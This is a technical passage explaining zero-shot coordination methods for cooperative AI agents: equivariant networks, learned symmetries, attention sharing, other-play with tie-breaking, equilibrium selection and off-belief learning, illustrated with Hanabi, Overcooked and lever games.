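A network that trains on randomly relabelled games has to learn from examples that all colours are equivalent, and it may learn this imperfectly. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, make the network equivariant by construction. They start with any network $\psi$ and a set $G$ of symmetries, and replace the network with

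$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\psi(g\,x)$$

For each symmetry $g$ in $G$, the program relabels the input $x$, runs the network, and translates the output back into the original labels. It then averages the results. Swapping two colours in the input reorders the terms in the sum and swaps those colours in each output, so the average has them swapped too. This works only if $G$ is a group, meaning that applying two of its relabellings in succession gives another relabelling in $G$, and that each can be undone by one in $G$.

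Using all 120 colour rearrangements would require 120 passes through the network for every move. Muglich and colleagues instead used a group of five, which shifts the colours around in a circle, and a group of ten, which also reverses their order. Ten agents trained and symmetrised with the group of ten averaged 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for the 12 agents that Hu and colleagues had trained by other-play with all 120 rearrangements. The standard errors were 0.42 and 0.65, so the difference is not convincing. The share of games that ended with a score of zero fell more clearly, from 30.8% to 19.7%.

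A developer can also apply the formula to a finished agent without any further training. With the group of ten, this changed the cross-play averages as follows:

| Agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base method (self-play) | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The formula leaves a perfectly equivariant network unchanged, but it improved the other-play agents, so their training had not made them fully equivariant. It did little for the self-play agents, which still scored zero in 82% of their games. Muglich and colleagues explain that if an agent plays very differently for each colour, averaging its behaviour across colours gives nearly random play. A random policy is also equivariant, so a developer who builds in the symmetry still has to find a good equivariant policy.

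### Learning which relabellings to use

Other-play and equivariant networks both need a list of symmetries. For Hanabi, the list follows from the rules, but in other tasks it is easy to leave something out. For example, Gessler and colleagues trained other-play agents on the OvercookedV2 layout Demo Cook Simple with only the two ingredients swapped at random, and the agents scored 47 in cross-play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* repeats this but centres each agent's view of the kitchen on the agent itself, and reports a score of 116.8. With the original view, agents had also formed conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen, which swapping ingredients does not prevent. The new view seems to account for most of the improvement, because ordinary self-play with it scored 104.2. Other-play scored 12.6 points higher than that, which is less than the standard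 error of the self-play score alone (17.8).

Other-play can also fail because its definition of a symmetry is strict. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions. If both choose the first, they get a point immediately, and if both choose the second, they get a point one step later. The two conventions are worth the same because the game has no discounting. But swapping the actions is not a symmetry, because it changes when the reward arrives. Other-play therefore has no relabelling to apply and becomes ordinary self-play, in which separate runs may settle on different conventions.

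Muglich, Forkel and colleagues propose a looser requirement. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal self-play policy, even if it changes the task's dynamics or rewards along the way:

$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^*_\alpha \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^*_\alpha\}$$

Here $\Pi^*_\alpha$ contains the best self-play policies among those that try every action sometimes, and try actions with a higher expected return more often. The number $\alpha$ sets how much they explore. Without exploration, a relabelling could be arbitrary in situations that optimal policies never reach. All exact symmetries of a task satisfy the looser requirement, and usually some other relabellings do too.

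A developer can learn these relabellings from play, without knowing the rules of the task. The steps in Hanabi were:

1. The developer trains six agents by ordinary self-play and freezes them.
2. The program picks two actions at random from the full list and swaps them.
3. It trains a second network to relabel the observations so that the frozen agents, with the two actions swapped, still score as highly as possible. Extra terms in the objective favour relabellings that still work in combination with others and that cancel out when applied twice.
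4. After 64 such attempts, the developer keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for other-play.
5. The developer trains five agents in this way and deploys the one with the highest return.

Five simulated developers each did all this independently, so they did not share a list. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues compared them with five that used ordinary self-play and five that used other-play with all 120 colour symmetries:

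| Training | Self-play | Cross-play, mean | Cross-play, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play, 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The 120 colour symmetries were exact and complete, yet the 11 approximate relabellings worked far better. Most of the clashes in this experiment must therefore have come from conventions that treat all colours alike, such as the one about the fifth card. Plain other-play also scored much lower here than its 2020 score of 15.32, so its results depend strongly on the underlying learning algorithm. The learned version requires a lot of computation, since each relabelling took 2.25 billion game steps to learn.

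The results in OvercookedV2 are much less encouraging. In a layout called Grounded Coordination Simple, the learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues point out that the gap between the two scores became much smaller, but this was mainly because the agents had become bad at the task with any partner. They also describe the method as limited because it depends heavily on which self-play agents the developer starts from and considers only relabellings that match actions and observations one to one.

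Loosening the requirement can also make other-play discard information that strangers could have used. In the game with the delayed point, swapping the two actions counts as an expected return symmetry. If other-play uses this swap, the partner is equally likely to end up with either action, so every joint policy has an expected return of one half. Two developers could have earned the full point by agreeing that their agents would always take the earlier reward. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues used the game only to check that their program could find the swap, which it did.

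### When the agents have no signal to coordinate on

If all the options in a task are interchangeable, other-play has no distinct option to choose, like the 0.9 lever, so the agents must break the tie during the episode, which they can sometimes do by watching each other. In a game used by Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, two players each choose one of three identical levers in each of two rounds. They get a point whenever they match, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Under the best other-play policy, each player starts with a random lever. If they match, both pull the same lever again. If they don't, both switch to the one lever neither has pulled. They match in the first round with probability 1/3 and always match in the second, so the expected return is 4/3.

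*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduces the Card Alignment Game, in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. They have seven steps to point at cards before they choose in private, but an ordinary agent does not see where its partner points. Random relabelling of the colours and positions leaves an other-play agent with no basis for choosing one card over another, so it scores no better than chance (0.2) with its training partner or with a new one.

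That paper's remedy, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), gives agents a substitute for following another person's gaze. Each agent's network contains an attention map, a grid of weights that shows which parts of the image the network is using most. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra layer of its own image. Other-play has given the two agents different labels, so the program first translates the map into the receiving agent's labels.

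The agents also need a reason to attend to the same useful things. During training, an object detector marks the objects that matter for the task, and the program adds up each agent's attention on each object. The share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at step $t$ is $p^i_t(e)$. An extra loss pulls this share toward $q^j_t(e)$, which is high for objects that the partner $j$ will attend to soon and lower for those it will attend to later:

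$$L = -\frac{1}{2T} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \sum_{e} q^j_t(e) \log p^i_t(e)$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. The program adds this loss, with a small weight, to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

Over 48 seeds of the card game, agents trained with MATE picked the same card in 87% of games with their own partners and 82% with strangers. Every part of the method was necessary. Without random relabelling, agents succeeded every time with their own partners but fell to chance with strangers. Without the partner's map, they did no better than under other-play. With the map but not the extra loss, they also stayed at chance. This last test is the fairest comparison with other-play, because plain other-play lacks the channel that MATE adds. In principle, other-play with that channel could break the tie as it does in the three-lever game, but the agents did not learn to.

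MATE also did well in a foraging task, where two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples and must pick up each one together. The agents scored 0.460 with their own partners and 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In Demo Cook Simple, MATE had the best cross-play score, 132.2, but its lead over the runner-up, which used no attention sharing and averaged 125.3, was smaller than the runner-up's standard error of 14.4. The comparison also leaves out agents trained from varied starting positions, which had done well in this layout, so it is unclear how much of MATE's result comes from better communication.

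### What the developers have to agree on

Other-play is a good choice only if the partner's developer also uses it, since no self-play partner pulls the 0.9 lever. The developers' code can differ, as other-play tolerated such differences in Wolski and colleagues' test in Yokai, but they must agree on the list of symmetries. If one firm's list omits the interchangeable levers, its other-play is the same as self-play, and its agent will never choose the same lever as the other firm's agent. Learned relabellings may reduce this risk. Agents from the five developers in the Hanabi experiment coordinated well without a shared list, although all five developers used the same program to find one.

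MATE requires a larger agreement because the deployed agents must send each other their attention maps in a common format while they work. Competing firms may be unwilling to expose that much of their systems. The experiments paired agents that differed only in their random seeds, so they did not test whether maps from differently built networks would be compatible.

Developers can use random relabelling even if their agents have different rewards. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) has each agent in a simulated population maximise its own expected return while all the agents' policies are randomly relabelled. The agents choose between two guesses and gain from conforming to their neighbours. Without relabelling, they could all settle on the same first guess before receiving any information from one another. Relabelling removes such arbitrary conventions, but it cannot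 settle disagreements between principals who prefer different outcomes.

Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can have several incompatible optimal policies, even when the developers share a reward, a complete list of symmetries and a rule.

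## Choosing between equally good targets

The proof by Hu and colleagues that other-play is the best equilibrium among learning rules assumes, without saying so, that only one policy maximises the other-play objective, apart from relabelled versions of it. Treutlein and colleagues argue that the claim fails without this assumption:

1. Developers who share no labels each train on their own relabelled copy of the task.
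2. A learning rule is optimal if the agents earn the highest possible expected return when every developer uses it.
3. Other-play requires only that each training run return some policy with the highest other-play value.
4. In some tasks, two policies both have that value but do badly when paired with each other.

A learning rule can therefore satisfy the definition of other-play without being optimal.

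### The label-free coordination game

Treutlein and colleagues define "sharing no labels" through isomorphisms. An isomorphism $f$ from task $D$ to task $E$ is like a symmetry, except that it relabels one task as another. It matches each player, state, action and observation in $D$ with exactly one in $E$ and preserves the rewards:

$$R^D(s, \mathbf{a}) = R^E(f(s), f(\mathbf{a}))$$

It also preserves all the probabilities, as a symmetry does.

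Suppose two players earn 1 if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and −1 otherwise. If someone swaps the numbers on the second player's levers, the players earn 1 for pulling levers with different numbers. The two tasks are isomorphic, but an agreement to always pull lever 1 earns the players 1 in the first task and −1 in the second.

In the label-free coordination game, the players are the principals and their strategies are learning rules. For a task $D$ with two agents, it goes as follows:

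1. Each principal $i$ gets a randomly relabelled copy $D_i$ of the task, in which plain numbers stand for the states, actions and observations.
2. Each principal trains a joint policy on its own copy, using its learning rule $\sigma_i$.
3. A random isomorphism $f_i$ from $D_i$ to $D$ translates the policy back into the original task.
4. One principal supplies the first agent and the other supplies the second. Both principals receive the return that this pair earns.

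The expected payoff is

$$U(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[J\big(f_1(\pi^A)_1,\, f_2(\pi^B)_2\big)\big], \qquad \pi^A \sim \sigma_1(D_1), \quad \pi^B \sim \sigma_2(D_2)$$

where the expectation also covers the random copies and translations. The label-free coordination problem is to find the one rule $\sigma$ to recommend to every principal so that $U(\sigma, \sigma)$ is as high as possible.

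Treutlein and colleagues also extend other-play so that exchanging the players can count as a symmetry. In some tasks, the best policy is then random. Suppose two interchangeable players each choose A or B, and the team gets 1 if they choose differently, −1/2 if both choose A and −1 if both choose B. With ordinary self-play, one player would learn A and the other B, for a return of 1. But if neither player can tell which role it has, each takes either role with equal probability, and the expected return is only 1/8. It rises slightly, to 1/7, if each player independently chooses A with probability 4/7. A training method that produces only deterministic policies would miss this solution.

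### Repeating or switching

The two-stage lever game is the counterexample to Hu and colleagues' claim. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers. The team gets 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled in the first.

The two levers are interchangeable, and so are the two players. In the first round, a policy that respects these symmetries can only pull each lever with probability 1/2, so the players match half the time. If they don't match, nothing in the task determines who should switch. Both players must therefore repeat their first choice with the same probability $p$. They match in the second round if exactly one of them repeats, so the expected reward after a mismatch is

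$$2p(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = -(1-2p)^2$$

The best they can do is to choose $p = 1/2$ and get 0 on average.

After a match, they can do better. They can both repeat the lever they pulled or both switch to the other one, and either way they are certain to match again. Neither policy depends on what the levers are called. Other-play draws one relabelling for the whole episode, so "the same lever as before" and "the other lever" keep their meaning from one round to the next. Both policies have the same expected return, and no policy has a higher other-play value:

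$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If one developer's agent repeats and the other's switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and the expected return falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
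| Agent switches after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The developers now face another lever game, with two policies instead of two levers. Of the 320 joint policies that Treutlein and colleagues trained with other-play, 163 converged to one policy and 157 to the other. If both are equally likely, the average cross-play score is 0, whereas two developers who always ended up with the same policy would score 0.5.

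The tie exists only because there are two levers. With ten, players who had matched could not both switch to "the other lever", because there would be nine others. Repeating would then be the only optimal choice.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why plain other-play left a gap of more than eight points in Hanabi. The clashing hint conventions in that experiment also treated all colours alike. However, Treutlein and colleagues did not test their explanation in Hanabi, and trained agents only approximate the best other-play value, so the conventions may not have exactly equal values.

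### Other-play with tie-breaking

Treutlein and colleagues fix other-play by adding a tie-breaking function $\chi$ that gives each policy a number. Each developer finds the policies with the highest other-play value and chooses the one with the highest $\chi$. The function must give incompatible policies different numbers, and relabelling the task must not change a policy's number. For instance, if $\chi$ is higher for policies in which a player's successive actions are more alike, developers would choose "repeat" in the two-stage game.

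They prove that this rule solves the label-free coordination problem. If all principals use it with the same $\chi$, their expected payoff equals the highest other-play value in the task, and no other rule they could all use gives more. This shared choice is also an equilibrium, so no principal gains by changing its rule alone.

The proof that no shared rule does better relies on the random labels. Training an agent on a randomly relabelled copy is equally likely to produce any of the agent's symmetric versions. Averaged over these versions, two agents trained with the same rule behave like a symmetry-equivariant joint policy. The return of such a policy equals its other-play value, so it cannot exceed the maximum other-play value. Other-play with tie-breaking reaches this maximum because every principal ends up with a compatible version of the same policy.

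Developers could not get the same result by agreeing on a random seed for training. Their copies of the task have different labels, so a shared seed would act on different data and would probably have the same effect as separate seeds.

To break ties in practice, each developer does the following:

1. It trains $K$ policies with other-play, using different seeds.
2. It plays 2,048 episodes with each policy, relabelling the agents at random.
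3. It rewrites the record of each episode in a form that does not depend on labels, by numbering things in the order in which they first appear. After a match in the two-stage game, each player's levers become 0, 0 if the player repeats and 0, 1 if it switches.
4. It feeds these records to a neural network that has fixed random weights and has had no training. The network turns each record into a number.
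5. It averages the numbers for each policy and keeps the policy with the highest average.

For two players, the average is an estimate of

$$\chi(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{f}\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[h(f(\iota(\tau)))\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the record of an episode, $\iota$ rewrites it without labels, $f$ runs over the two possible orders of the players, and $h$ is the random network. The developers have to share $h$, but it doesn't matter which random weights it has.

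Treutlein and colleagues prove that a slightly different version of this function breaks all ties with probability 1 if the task has finitely many incompatible optimal policies. That version also takes a description of the task as input. They left this input out of their experiments because including it was harder to program.

### Two experiments

The experiments used the two-stage game and a longer one, the asymmetric lever game, in which each player has three levers. In each of the first two rounds, the team gets 1 if both players pull their first lever or both pull their second, and −1 otherwise. In the third round, the team gets 1 if the first player pulls its third lever, whatever the second player does.

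The extra job in the third round makes the players distinguishable, so after a mismatch in the first round, a policy can have one particular player switch while the other repeats, which guarantees a match in the second round. The expected return is 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 2 in total. Four incompatible policies achieve this, because either player can be the one who switches after a mismatch, and after a match the players can either both repeat or both switch.

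For each game, Treutlein and colleagues divided 320 trained policies into ten groups of 32. Each group stood for one developer, who chose a policy by comparing up to 32 candidates. They repeated the choice with 20 random networks and measured the average cross-play score between the ten developers:

| Policies each developer compares | Two-stage lever game | Asymmetric lever game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
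| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

A simple calculation explains the improvement in the two-stage game. If a developer trains two policies, there is a 3/4 probability that at least one is of the kind that the network ranks higher. Two such developers choose the same kind with probability $9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8$, so their expected score is $\tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.5 - \tfrac{3}{8} \times 0.5 = 0.125$, which is close to the measured 0.14. With eight policies, a developer almost always has at least one of the higher-ranked kind.

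One of these games has only two incompatible solutions and the other has four, and Treutlein and colleagues trained all the policies for both in about three days on a 2017 laptop. A large game may have far more solutions than a developer can train. Two developers could then choose from lists with no policy in common, and the tie-breaking function would not help them.

### Why an arbitrary tie-break is unsatisfactory

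Treutlein and colleagues object to their own solution. They consider "repeat" the more reasonable policy in the two-stage game, but only four of their 20 random networks ranked it higher. With any of the other 16, every developer would have trained agents that abandon a lever as soon as it has worked. Such agents coordinate perfectly, but only because their developers agreed on an arbitrary network, and zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary conventions. Developers can't agree on "lever 1" in the label-free problem, but they can still agree on a list of random weights that serves the same purpose.

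Treutlein and colleagues think that even a well-chosen tie-break would give the wrong answer in the asymmetric game. Every policy with the highest other-play value, which is 2, has one particular player switch after a mismatch, and they consider the choice of player arbitrary. They would prefer both players to choose again at random. If the players also repeat their choices after a match, this policy has an expected return of 1.5, so other-play with tie-breaking can never select it. But separate developers who used plain other-play scored 0.90 in the experiment, so the policy with a return of 1.5 would have been much better for developers with no way to agree on who switches.

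The objection is more serious with some partners than with others. Treutlein and colleagues accept that if a central authority can recommend one tie-breaking function to everyone, the method may be an easy way to coordinate over many tasks. The choice of function is then arbitrary but no more harmful than a law that makes everybody drive on the left. The method fails with partners who don't follow the recommendation, such as people, who have no reason to behave as the random network requires.

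### What developers may agree on

This is why Treutlein and colleagues would let developers share high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code. In their revised problem, each developer writes its own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. Because the shared ideas must work in many tasks, developers cannot use them to settle arbitrary choices one by one. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the difference between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and give no formal definition.

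Whether a rule still works when the task changes may be a better test than how short it is. "Repeat after a match" and "switch after a match" are equally short, and both can be stated without mentioning any code, so brevity doesn't distinguish them. But players can repeat a successful choice with any number of levers, while they can switch to "the other lever" only if there are two. Treutlein and colleagues also suggest relying on biases that all the developers already have, such as a preference for simple policies, which could justify repeating as well. They cite a similar, older method by Boutilier (1999), in which agents choose at random between optimal actions until they coordinate.

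They also suggest choosing the policy that training returns most often. This needs no shared network, but its usefulness depends on the task. In the asymmetric game, 140 of the 320 runs produced the same policy, about twice as many as produced any other. In the two-stage game, the runs split 163 to 157, so evenly that two developers could easily find different majorities. The counts may also depend on details of the training program, which the developers are not allowed to share.

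Such details affected Treutlein and colleagues' own experiments. They added a bonus for random behaviour to the training objective, partly so that separate runs would behave alike wherever an agent's action makes no difference to the return. They tried four sizes for the bonus and chose 0.5. Developers who shared only the high-level idea of rewarding randomness, and not this parameter, might have ended up with more incompatible policies. But such differences between programs did little harm in Wolski and colleagues' test of other-play in Yokai, so the high-level idea was enough at least in that game.

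Hayler and colleagues tested a coordination-friendly definition, a short plain-language text that independent developers could all put in the prompts of their language-model agents. Under their hand-written version, an agent should avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace, and any division of roles between symmetric players that could be reversed. This version lowered the rate of coordination failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. When agents wrote whole policies as code, however, it narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games.

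The definition also made agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where they should have formed a convention as they played. Hayler and colleagues prefer this to agents that rely on arbitrary conventions and fail badly, but it is still a drawback. An instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions has to allow conventions formed during play, such as repeating a lever that has just worked. The text also does not settle the asymmetric lever game. It forbids reversible roles only when the players are symmetric, whereas Treutlein and colleagues object to naming who switches even though the players in that game have different jobs.

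### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating when several choices would work equally well. They can choose a focal point, which is an option that stands out to everyone involved. In his example, two friends who lose each other in New York both go to a famous place. A focal point usually stands out because of its name, history or appearance. Treutlein and colleagues call this exogenous information because it is not part of the task's dynamics or rewards, and the label-free problem is defined to exclude it.

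Players can earn more by using focal points than by following any rule that ignores labels. If ten levers are all worth 1 but one is red, two players who expect each other to choose the red one always match. In the version where one lever is worth 0.9, they could earn 1 by both choosing a red lever worth 1, while other-play agents would earn 0.9.

The same option may not stand out to both agents. Alphabetical order, for example, can break a tie differently in different languages. Hayler and colleagues point out that "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Labels and rewards can also favor different choices. Some language models pick a lever marked with a red arrow, while others pick one with a slightly higher reward. A developer can safely use a focal point only if they know that the partner sees the same labels and gives them the same weight.

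### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have long studied how to choose between equilibria without relying on labels. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out a procedure that selects one equilibrium in any game. They used two criteria that often agree but conflict in some versions of the stag hunt. In this game, two hunters choose separately between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which each can catch alone. Suppose each hunter's own payoff is:

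| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium, and some player more. The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant because both hunters get 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance compares how much a player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses $4 - 3 = 1$, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses $3 - 0 = 3$. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives $1 \times 1 = 1$ for stag and $3 \times 3 = 9$ for hare. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant because its product is larger.

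The same payoffs show why uncertainty favours the hare. If a hunter thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability $p$, hunting stag is worth $4p$ on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only if $p$ is above 3/4. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi later favoured risk dominance.

Other-play resembles payoff dominance. Once it has removed the differences between interchangeable options, it selects the highest return without accounting for the possibility that the partner's developer used another rule. If the hunters' shared reward were the sum of their payoffs, other-play would select the stag. A developer who is unsure whether its partner uses the same rule might reasonably prefer the hare.

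Neither criterion distinguishes between options that are exactly alike. The nine levers worth 1 have equal payoffs and equal risks, and so do "repeat" and "switch". Comparing levers two at a time can also mislead. A lever worth 1 beats the 0.9 lever on payoff, and also on risk because $1 \times 1$ is more than $0.9 \times 0.9$. But strangers cannot coordinate on a lever worth 1 because there are eight others like it, which these comparisons ignore.

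Harsanyi and Selten's full theory avoids this mistake because its solution must respect the symmetries of the game, so it cannot single out one of the nine levers. But it may treat too many choices as interchangeable. To apply it, Treutlein and colleagues rewrite a task so that a separate decision-maker chooses each player's action in each situation. A symmetry can then rearrange the levers in the second round without rearranging them in the first. As a result, players have no way to identify "the same lever as before", so they cannot repeat a successful choice.

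This lowers the average score in the two-stage game with ten levers. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, players would pull levers at random in both rounds and lose 0.8 per round on average, for a total of −1.6. With other-play, they would also lose 0.8 on average in the first round. In the second, they would pull the same lever again if they had matched and otherwise choose at random between the two levers already pulled, gaining 0.1 on average, for a total of −0.7. The comparison is informal because Treutlein and colleagues consider it unclear how best to apply the theory to Dec-POMDPs. They add that computing the theory's solution would be infeasible for large games.

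With two levers, other-play has the opposite problem. It includes too few symmetries to treat "repeat" and "switch" as interchangeable, so developers can settle on either. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate notion of symmetry could remove the need for tie-breaks while still letting agents use what happened earlier in the episode.

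## Targets that read no convention into a partner's past actions

A rule that removes arbitrary labels still allows conventions that treat all labels alike, such as hinting any colour in Hanabi to mean "play your fifth card". Such a convention works only if the partner has learned to read that meaning into the hint. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a learning rule under which agents don't read such meanings into a partner's actions. If a player hints that a card is green, the partner learns that the card is green and nothing more. The paper calls this grounded information because it follows from the rules of the game, whatever the player's reason for the hint.

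An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy, $\pi_0$, had chosen them, but it expects everyone to follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning, from now on. The base policy is usually one that picks legal actions at random, so the agent infers nothing from a partner's choice of action. It can still plan to give a useful hint, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the fact the hint reveals.

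### Beliefs, values and a single result

Let $\tau$ be the full record of a game so far, including everything hidden from the players, and let $\tau^i$ be the part that agent $i$ has seen. The agent's belief is the probability of each full record, given what it has seen and the assumption that everyone has followed $\pi_0$:

$$B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i) = P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$$

If $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the reward that the team can expect from $\tau$ onward when everyone follows $\pi_1$, the value of the agent's position is

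$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big]$$

The value of an action $a$ is its immediate reward plus the value of the record $\tau'$ that results from it:

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]$$

The new policy gives better actions a higher probability:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/\eta\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/\eta\big)}$$

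The temperature $\eta$ is positive. When it is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action and chooses with equal probability among actions that tie.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given base policy and temperature lead to exactly one $\pi_1$, provided that players take turns and the game has a maximum length. The proof works backwards from the last move. Nothing can be earned after that move, so its values depend only on the rewards and the belief, and $\pi_0$ fixes the belief. The formula turns these values into one set of probabilities. The values at the move before also depend on what $\pi_1$ does later, which the previous step of the proof has already determined. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the start.

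Self-play has no fixed starting point, because the best way to signal and the partner's best way to interpret signals depend on each other. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by fixing the interpretation in advance. If two developers use the same base policy and temperature and compute the result exactly, their agents perform as well with each other as with their own training partners.

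### The cat-and-dog game

In Forkel and colleagues' version of a game from the off-belief learning paper, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on, leave it off, give up 3 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for 1 point.

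Self-play leads to a code. Alice might turn the light on for a cat and leave it off for a dog, so that Bob always guesses correctly and the team gets 10. The opposite code also earns 10. If an Alice who learned one code meets a Bob who learned the other, he is always wrong and they get −10. Separate runs settle on either code with equal probability, so the average between strangers is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-10) = 0$$

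Under off-belief learning with a random base policy, Bob assumes that Alice would have turned on the light with the same probability, $f$, for either pet. His belief after seeing the light is

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{\tfrac12 f}{\tfrac12 f + \tfrac12 f} = \tfrac12$$

A guess is therefore worth 0 on average, and he prefers to end the game for 1. If Alice removes the barrier, he sees the pet and guesses correctly. Alice expects Bob to respond in this way, so her options at a low temperature are:

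| Alice's action | Bob's response | Return if revealing costs 3 | Return if revealing costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | Ends the game | 1 | 1 |
| Reveal the pet | Guesses correctly | 7 | 2 |
| End the game | None | 1 | 1 |

Alice reveals the pet whether doing so loses the team 3 or 8 of the 10 points that a shared code would earn, but the team gets the same score with a stranger. Other-play also leads her to reveal the pet, but the developer must first specify that swapping the pets together with the light's two positions leaves the game unchanged. Heavy entropy regularisation, which rewards random behaviour, leads her to reveal the pet when the penalty is 3 points, but Forkel and colleagues found that she ends the game instead when it is 8.

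Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs in their own version, where revealing the pet took 5 off the score. All of them learned to reveal it and scored 5 with any partner.

### Training with imagined hands

In a small game, a program can calculate every belief and work backwards as in the proof. One later study, *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used exact beliefs so that errors in a learned belief would not affect its results. Hanabi has far too many histories for this, so Hu and colleagues approximate the beliefs with a neural network:

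1. The base policy plays many games with itself. A network, called the belief model, learns to predict a player's own hidden cards from what that player has seen.
2. Agents play real games with the current version of $\pi_1$, with some random exploration.
3. At each turn, the program draws a hand for the acting player from the belief model and sets up an imagined game in which the player holds that hand.
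4. The program carries out the player's action in both games. In the imagined game, the partner then responds according to $\pi_1$.
5. The program adds the two rewards from the imagined game to the estimated value of the player's next turn there. It adjusts the estimated value of the action toward this total, which is

$$r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid \tau'^{\,i}_{t+2})$$

The imagined hands prevent conventions from forming. Suppose a partner happens to hint green only for playable cards. In the real games, green-hinted cards would then always be playable, and an ordinary learner would pick up the pattern. In the imagined games, green-hinted cards are playable only as often as they would be after a random hint. An ordinary learner given the grounded beliefs as an extra input could still develop conventions and ignore what the input was meant to represent.

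Steps 3 and 4 need a simulator that the developer can set to any state. This is easy for a card game, but it would be much harder for a robot that learns only from physical trials.

### What each level adds

The developer can repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the base policy to get level 2, then use level 2 as the base policy for level 3, and so on. At level 1, a Hanabi player treats its partner's hints as randomly chosen. At level 2, it assumes that its partner chose hints as a level-1 player would, to share useful facts. If the partner avoids an action that looks good, the level-2 player can also infer that the partner knows of a problem with that action.

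Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure how much agents rely on such inferences. For each card an agent plays, they calculate the probability that the card will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Their "convention gap" is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. If five cards have an average predicted failure rate of 40% and one of them fails, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4 at level 2 and 21.7 at level 5.

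Most of the level-5 gap comes from one habit, playing a card as soon as the partner has hinted its colour. This accounts for 18% of plays at level 1 and 40% at level 5. We would expect 41% of these level-5 plays to fail based on literal information alone, but fewer than 1% do. A colour hint in effect comes to mean "this card is playable". Nobody chose this convention, but level-1 players already tend to hint playable cards and the higher levels build on that tendency, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that "play your fifth card" is.

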